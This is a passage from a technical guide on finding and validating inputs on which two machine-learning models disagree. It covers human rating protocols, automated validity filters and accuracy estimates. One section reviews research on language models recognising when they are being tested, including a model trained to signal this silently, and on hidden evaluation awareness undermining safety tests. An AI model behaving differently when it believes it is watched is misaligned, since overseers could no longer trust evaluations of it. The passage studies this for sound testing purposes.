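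A tester can find inputs on which two models disagree by replacing HARDEN's score with the gap between the models' success rates. If model A answers a variant correctly nine times out of ten and model B three times out of ten, the gap is 0.6. As long as the first check has worked, the known answer shows which model is wrong without a further judge. Kumaran and colleagues have not measured whether questions that are hard for one model are hard for others, so it is unknown how many of HARDEN's existing questions would separate two models.

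The writing model can also learn from its results through training. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train one model to write prompts $x$ that make another model produce a chosen response $y$. With $p_m$ as the model under test and $p_\theta$ as the writer, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_m(x)\big].$$

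The first term rewards prompts that make the response likely. The second is the entropy of the writer's output, and it rewards variety. The third penalises prompts to which the model under test assigns low probability, which discourages gibberish. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the balance between the terms.

Even so, some training runs settled on a single strategy. To make a model produce "over the lazy dog", the writer can start the familiar sentence about the fox or ask the model to repeat the phrase. In these runs, the writer mostly learned to ask for repetition. Li and colleagues responded by training in rounds and penalising whatever earlier rounds had learned to write, which led to new strategies.

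For two models, the first term could become $\log p_A(y \mid x) - \log p_B(y \mid x)$. A request to repeat a phrase would then get almost no reward, because both models would comply. The prompt-writing model might still rely on another single trick, such as one subject that only model B refuses to discuss, so the penalty on similarity to earlier prompts would remain useful. The third term is not enough to make prompts realistic, because a sentence can be fluent and still be something no user would ask.

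### Where model-written prompts go wrong

Many of the prompts in the study by Zhang and colleagues don't sound like something a person would type. One asks the chatbot for a "fully transparent" account of "your bank's" method of assessing loans, as if the chatbot were a bank. Another demands a comedy routine that is "unapologetically dark" and "boundary-shattering". The step that makes the user lean heavily towards one value probably encourages this. On the prompts that divided the twelve models most, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied less than 10% of the time. A popular chatbot would probably comply with everyday requests much more often.

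The neutral versions partly solve this problem. If the models also differ on the neutral version of a question, the difference does not depend on the exaggerated tone. A tester can also have the prompt-writing model adapt real user prompts, much as HARDEN starts from existing questions. Another problem with stilted prompts is that some models detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

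The writing model's refusals leave gaps in the prompt set. About 9% of the planned prompts are missing from the set of Zhang and colleagues, and they note that genuine biological and chemical risks are under-represented because safety measures blocked many of the requests to write about them. The remaining prompts on these subjects include many harmless questions that some model refused, such as a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Counting those disagreements would make the models look overcautious, since the dangerous requests that they rightly refuse are largely absent. All three writing models were also among the twelve under test, so the subjects they avoided as writers are likely to be ones on which their own answers needed checking. A tester should record how many attempts failed on each subject and fill the gaps with prompts from specialists.

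*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that models differ systematically in what they write when the prompt suggests no topic. A tester who asks one model for "a thousand varied questions" will therefore get questions that reflect that model's preferences. The value pairs counteract this by supplying the subject from outside, and using three writing models mixes three sets of preferences. But the list of values came from conversations with Claude, so the list may over-represent the concerns of Claude's users. A company running its own comparison can get better subjects from its log of customer requests and use the writing model to fill in the combinations that the log lacks.

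## Checking that the inputs are realistic and the disagreements mean something

A search that rewards disagreement collects any input on which two models differ, including unreadable images, prompts no user would write and questions with two right answers. The tester has to remove these before drawing conclusions about the models. The first check is whether the input is valid, because it makes no sense to ask which model is right about an unreadable image.

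### Having people rate a random sample

An input can be valid without being realistic. For example, Riccio and Tonella describe a digitally altered picture of a dog that people may still recognise as an animal, although it looks extremely unrealistic. Raters should therefore judge both what an input shows and whether it could turn up in use. They find the second judgement harder, and in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, people rejected many real financial questions. A tester should therefore include real inputs among those being rated, for comparison. If raters accept 60% of the real inputs and 55% of the generated ones, the generated ones are nearly as realistic as this test can show.

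Nobody wants to rate 10,000 disagreement inputs, but a random sample of under 400 is usually enough. If a share $p$ of the collection is valid, the share in a random sample of $n$ will fall within $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ of it 95% of the time. This margin is widest at $p = 0.5$, where $p(1-p) = 0.25$. Setting it to 5 percentage points and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 384.$$

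The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the collection. For a collection of $N$ inputs, the sample can shrink from $n$ to $n/(1 + (n-1)/N)$, which is still 364 when $N$ is 7,000.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used samples of 364 to 384 images to compare their search tool, DiffGAN, with the mutation tool DRfuzz. Their protocol is a good model:

1. They pooled the images from three runs of each tool and removed exact duplicates.
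2. They drew a random sample from each pool.
3. They shuffled the two tools' images together and hid which tool had made each one.
4. Three experts separately marked each image as valid or invalid. Written criteria ruled out even blends of two digits, incomplete digits, random shapes and blank images.
5. An image counted as valid if at least two experts accepted it.
6. They measured how well the experts agreed and calculated a 95% interval for each valid share.

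The experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.70. If each expert accepts 85% of the images, two of them will agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ by chance. A kappa of 0.70 then means they agree on about 92% of the images.

The protocol removes exact duplicates but leaves near-copies that differ by a pixel, so one fault can fill much of the sample. The final significance test is also unsound. Aghababaeyan and colleagues resampled their ratings 1,000 times for each of four pairs of models, which gave 4,000 estimates per tool of the share of valid inputs, and then treated these as separate measurements. Resampling more often can make such a result arbitrarily significant. The intervals are more informative. For one pair, people accepted 80% of DiffGAN's digits and 79% of DRfuzz's, and the margin on that difference is about 6 points at this sample size.

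If raters judge only whether an input is valid, the tester also doesn't learn its correct label, which is needed to tell which model is right. Riccio and Tonella asked raters to pick one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit". For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they offered the expected class, the class the model had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. To compare two models, a tester can offer both models' labels in random order, along with "both", "something else" and "cannot tell".

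Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 raters through a crowdsourcing site and assigned two to each image. They admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% and included one question with an obvious answer in every survey to catch careless raters. This method works for digits, but medical scans need doctors as raters.

They also discarded every image on which the two raters disagreed, which raised the reported share of valid images. For the 20 ImageNet images made by the search tool SINVAD, the raters agreed on only ten and both accepted six. This was reported as 60% valid, but six is only 30% of the 20. Maryam and colleagues also used two raters per image but divided by all the images, so split votes lowered the valid share. A third rater settles most split votes. If competent people still disagree about an input, it is ambiguous, and the tester should set it aside.

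### Automated filters

Rating 384 inputs shows what share of a collection is valid, but not which of the remaining thousands to discard. Testers decide that with automated filters, most of which measure how closely an input resembles real data.

If a GAN made the images, its discriminator can also be used to filter them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues add a second filter that compares each image with the most similar real one in brightness, contrast and structure. They labelled 1,000 generated images by hand and found that the invalid ones scored below 40%, so they discard everything under that score. Many invalid images still get through both filters.

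A third kind of filter uses a variational autoencoder trained on the same data as the models under test, because it rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. Dola and colleagues calculate how probable the original input is, given the rebuilt version, and reject the input if the probability is too low. They choose the threshold that best separates the original dataset from a second one that they treat as invalid. The second dataset has images of the same size but different contents, such as clothes for a digit classifier. A threshold chosen this way may not reject a shape halfway between a 3 and an 8.

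A similar filter, SelfOracle, needs no invalid examples. It fits a probability distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training data, and the tester chooses what share of ordinary inputs it may wrongly reject.

Riccio and Tonella compared both autoencoder filters with people's judgements on images from five test generators. The filters agreed with people 78% of the time on average, less often than a rule that accepted every image would have, because people accepted most of the images. The table leaves out images on which the two raters disagreed. Its last column and last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

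| | Dola and colleagues' filter | SelfOracle | Accepting every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, digits | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| Agreement with people, house numbers | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| Agreement with people, ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Invalid images caught | 40 of 95 | 29 of 95 | 0 of 95 |
| Valid images discarded | 216 of 819 | 107 of 819 | 0 of 819 |

On digits, Dola and colleagues' filter rejected 138 images, all of which people had accepted, and passed all 19 that people rejected. Many of the wrongly rejected digits had backgrounds that were not completely black, unlike those in the training set. On ImageNet, both filters passed everything, including SINVAD's incoherent patchworks. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on so many varied photographs learns enough small features to rebuild almost any picture.

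The filters' mistakes are especially harmful when looking for disagreements because, as with the red square, a filter that measures familiarity removes inputs the tester wants. One of the five generators, DeepJanus, draws house numbers as plain black-and-white outlines, which look nothing like the photographs in the training data. Dola and colleagues' filter rejected all 76 of its images on which the raters agreed, although people could read 46 of them.

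Screening the starting points too strictly also loses valid inputs. In one of Merabishvili and colleagues' experiments on digits, people confirmed 15 valid images that exposed a fault. Twelve came from starting points that had failed the first confidence check and passed only after truncation, so the tool would have lost them if it had dropped the failures.

A better filter can learn from people's decisions. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a company that adds artificial snow to South Korean photographs of power-grid equipment to test its software for Canadian conditions. Some of the altered images were useless, for example because the snow hid the equipment completely. The method scores each pair of original and altered images on 13 measures of similarity, and a small classifier trained on labelled pairs uses these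 scores to predict whether the alteration is valid. The method accepts the classifier's confident predictions, and a person labels some of the remaining pairs. The classifier is then retrained, and the process repeats until no pairs are left.

This filter reached an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9 percentage points better than two earlier filters that each used a single measure, one of them based on an autoencoder. About 7.5 points of the gain came from asking people during the process. This accuracy took a lot of labelling, since the comparison with the earlier filters used labels for 25% to 75% of each dataset. Ghobari and colleagues warn that thresholds may not carry over from one dataset to another, because the measures take very different values. The method needs an original for every image, so it suits altered photographs better than images generated from scratch.

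A tester should check any filter against human judgments before relying on it. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) did this to choose an automatic check for unsafe images. Two people labelled 400 random images and settled their differences by discussion. Three existing tools agreed with their labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images, and the study used the third. For disagreement inputs, people should also label some that the filter rejected. If they accept 30 out of 100 rejected inputs, the filter is discarding good test cases, and the tester should loosen it or have people review the rejects.

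Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates, cannot replace any of these checks, although some tools use it to measure how thorough a test set is. Dola and colleagues found that 100 valid images made by DeepXplore activated 69% of a small network's neurons, and that adding 100 invalid ones raised the figure to 81%.

### Distribution measures

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures the distance between the two sets' features. For a single feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each set, it would be

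$$(\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{real}} - \sigma_{\text{gen}})^2.$$

The full version does this for all the features at once and includes how they vary together. A lower value means the sets are more alike. The related Kernel Inception Distance is more reliable for small sets.

These measures are useful for choosing a generator. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used them to choose DiffGAN's GAN, comparing 10,000 random images from each candidate with 10,000 real ones ten times. The measures are much less useful for judging the disagreement inputs. A set of only real 4s and 9s would be far from the full range of digits, although every image in it would be genuine. FID also can't be used to judge a single image.

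### When a language model recognises the test

A text prompt can be fluent, answerable and plausible to a human reader and still be detectable by the model as a test. If models behave differently when they detect a test, two of them may disagree during testing but agree in use, or the reverse.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well twelve models tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The newest models from Anthropic,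 OpenAI and Google each scored highest in their family.

Asking a model directly shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it thinks about tests when nobody asks. Recognition can increase while unprompted mentions of testing decrease. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

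A difference like this could create a disagreement by itself. Suppose both versions refuse 20% of borderline requests in ordinary use and 60% when they recognise a test. At the recognition rates above, the older version would refuse $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 25\%$ of the test prompts, and the newer one $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.455 = 38\%$. The tester would report a gap of 13 points that doesn't exist in ordinary use. Recognition can also hide a difference, if one model is more reckless than the other in ordinary use but both are careful when they recognise a test.

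The evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues list studies in which strengthening or weakening this belief changed behaviour on safety tests, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. They also cite a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

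Checking the model's reasoning for such statements is not enough, because a model may distinguish tests from real use without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a linear readout of internal activity to separate the two kinds of prompt in six open-weight models. Its AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, at the layer where it worked best. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the readout barely predicted which answers would show it, with a correlation below 0.19. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

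Testers also cannot yet reliably determine from a model's internals whether it has classified an input as a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it classified an input as a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for predicting the sign from the model's internal activity, and none worked reliably.

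Their results also suggest which prompts a model is likely to recognize as tests. With a system prompt that reminded the model of its habit, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, 5.0% of harmful requests from a safety benchmark, and 14.8% of real user conversations. The training examples had paired the sign with benchmark questions, so these rates apply more to this model than to models in general. But the untrained version also tended to remark that multiple-choice questions looked like test questions, so a tester should rewrite exam-style prompts as ordinary requests.

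Li and colleagues recommend reporting how well a model recognises tests alongside its test results. To compare two models, a tester can ask each one, in a separate conversation, whether each prompt looks like a test, then check whether the models still disagree on the prompts that neither recognises as a test. If they don't, the disagreement probably depends on a model recognising that it is being tested.

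Using the same fixed questions for every model lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08, so a difference in recognition may only reflect the wording of the questions. Every model also judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than conversations with the other models, and regenerating the last few replies did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues therefore advise testing each model on real conversations from its own family. It remains possible that a model answers such questions dishonestly.

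### What one disagreement shows

Models can disagree for several reasons even on an input that passes these checks. Both may be wrong, or both right, as on a third of the photographs in the MAD competition.

As with the upside-down 6, the judge should ignore the original label. Riccio and Tonella started every search on digits and house numbers from a 5, but only 9% of the SINVAD house numbers that people found valid still showed a 5.

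A judge's mistakes matter most when they all favour the same model. Suppose that 100 disagreements really split 50 to 50 and the judge gets ten of them wrong. The split stays at 50 to 50 if five mistakes favour each model, but becomes 60 to 40 if all ten favour model A. When people check a sample of the verdicts, the tester should therefore count the mistakes that favour each model. Showing the judge the two answers in both orders removes some of the bias.

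With language models, the disagreement may also be due to chance. Two identical models that each answer yes with 95% probability on each question will disagree on about 9.5% of questions. When the tester asks those questions again, the models will again disagree on only about 9.5% of them. Selecting on a noisy score favors lucky cases, so the tester should rerun the selected prompts with fresh samples and report only the second result.

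### What the disagreements say about accuracy

Disagreements on randomly drawn inputs give the exact difference in accuracy between two models. Let $d$ be the share of inputs on which they disagree, and let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the shares of those disagreements in which only A or only B is right. When both models are right or both are wrong, the input adds the same amount to each model's accuracy and cancels out of the difference. This leaves

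$$\text{acc}_A - \text{acc}_B = d\,(w_A - w_B).$$

If models A and B disagree on 1% of inputs, and A is right on 70% of those and B on 30%, A's overall accuracy is higher by $0.01 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.004$, or 0.4 percentage points.

In the DiffGAN experiments, the first pair of digit classifiers disagreed on 82 of 10,000 test images, split about 53 to 29. The formula gives $0.0082 \times (53 - 29)/82 = 0.0024$, or 0.24 percentage points, which matches the gap between their accuracies.

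If 10,000 random inputs yield 100 disagreements, labelling those 100 gives as much information about the accuracy gap as labelling all 10,000. If one model is right on 70 of them and the other on 30, the estimated gap is 0.4 percentage points. Its standard error is about $\sqrt{70 + 30}/10{,}000$, or 0.1 points, so the true gap probably lies between 0.2 and 0.6 points. This method estimates only the difference in accuracy, which could be the same for two models near 99% as for two near 60%.

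The comparison fails if the tester labels only the strongest disagreements. Suppose A is right on 65 of the 100 disagreements and B on 35, but the ten with the highest scores are all cases where A is confidently wrong. A tester who labels only those ten will conclude that B is better, although A's accuracy is 0.3 points higher. Ranking by disagreement favours inputs on which some model is very confident, so it reflects overconfidence as much as accuracy.

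The tester can correct for this when the selection comes from a random pool. In the example, the tester only needs to label the top ten and a random 30 of the other 90, and count each of the 30 three times. On average, this gives the right totals of 65 and 35. The same weighting works whenever the tester knows each input's chance of selection and every disagreement has a nonzero chance.

Inputs from a search can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how often users would send them. The number of disagreements found depends mostly on how long the search runs, and the share each model gets right is misleading too. For the same pair of digit classifiers, the stronger model was right on 742 of 1,000 searched images and the weaker on 121, with both wrong on the rest. Multiplying the difference, 0.621, by the disagreement rate on ordinary images gives an accuracy gap of $0.0082 \times 0.621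 = 0.0051$, or 0.51 percentage points, about twice the true gap.

### Confirming the finding on real inputs

A disagreement on generated inputs is best treated as a hypothesis about real inputs. Suppose two models disagree on a set of generated house-number images, many of which have grey backgrounds. The tester can collect 300 real photographs of house numbers on grey backgrounds and 300 on other backgrounds, and run both models on all of them. If the models disagree on 30 of the grey photographs and 6 of the others, the background probably matters. If they disagree on none of the grey photographs, the true disagreement rate on such photographs is probably below 1%, and the generated images may have contained an artefact that real photographs lack.

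A quicker method is to search for real pictures that resemble the generated ones, as the DiG-IN study did for CLIP. Finding one that causes the failure proves that the failure can happen. The failure rate among these pictures is far higher than users would see, because they were found by searching for the failure. To estimate the rate users would see, the tester needs a random sample from the log of actual inputs. If the log contains no example of the failure, the tester can sometimes stage one, for example by photographing a red square.

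A reader can judge a set of disagreement inputs if its report states:

- which versions of the models it compares, with what settings, and how accurate each is on ordinary inputs;
- where the candidates came from, how many the models ran on, how many disagreements that produced, and what rule chose the ones in the set;
- how often each model disagrees with itself, and how many of the chosen disagreements appeared again on a fresh run;
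- who rated the inputs, how many they rated, what they were asked, how well they agreed, and what happened to split votes;
- the share of valid inputs with its margin of error, and the share that raters accepted among real inputs mixed into the same set;
- which filters the tester used, where the thresholds came from, and what people thought of a sample of the rejects;
- for language models, how often each one recognises the prompts as a test;
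- the number of cases in which only A was right, only B was right, both were, neither was, or nobody could tell;
- the disagreement rate on random real inputs, kept apart from every figure for selected or generated ones;
- at least one real example of each failure that the report describes, or a statement that the tester looked and found none.
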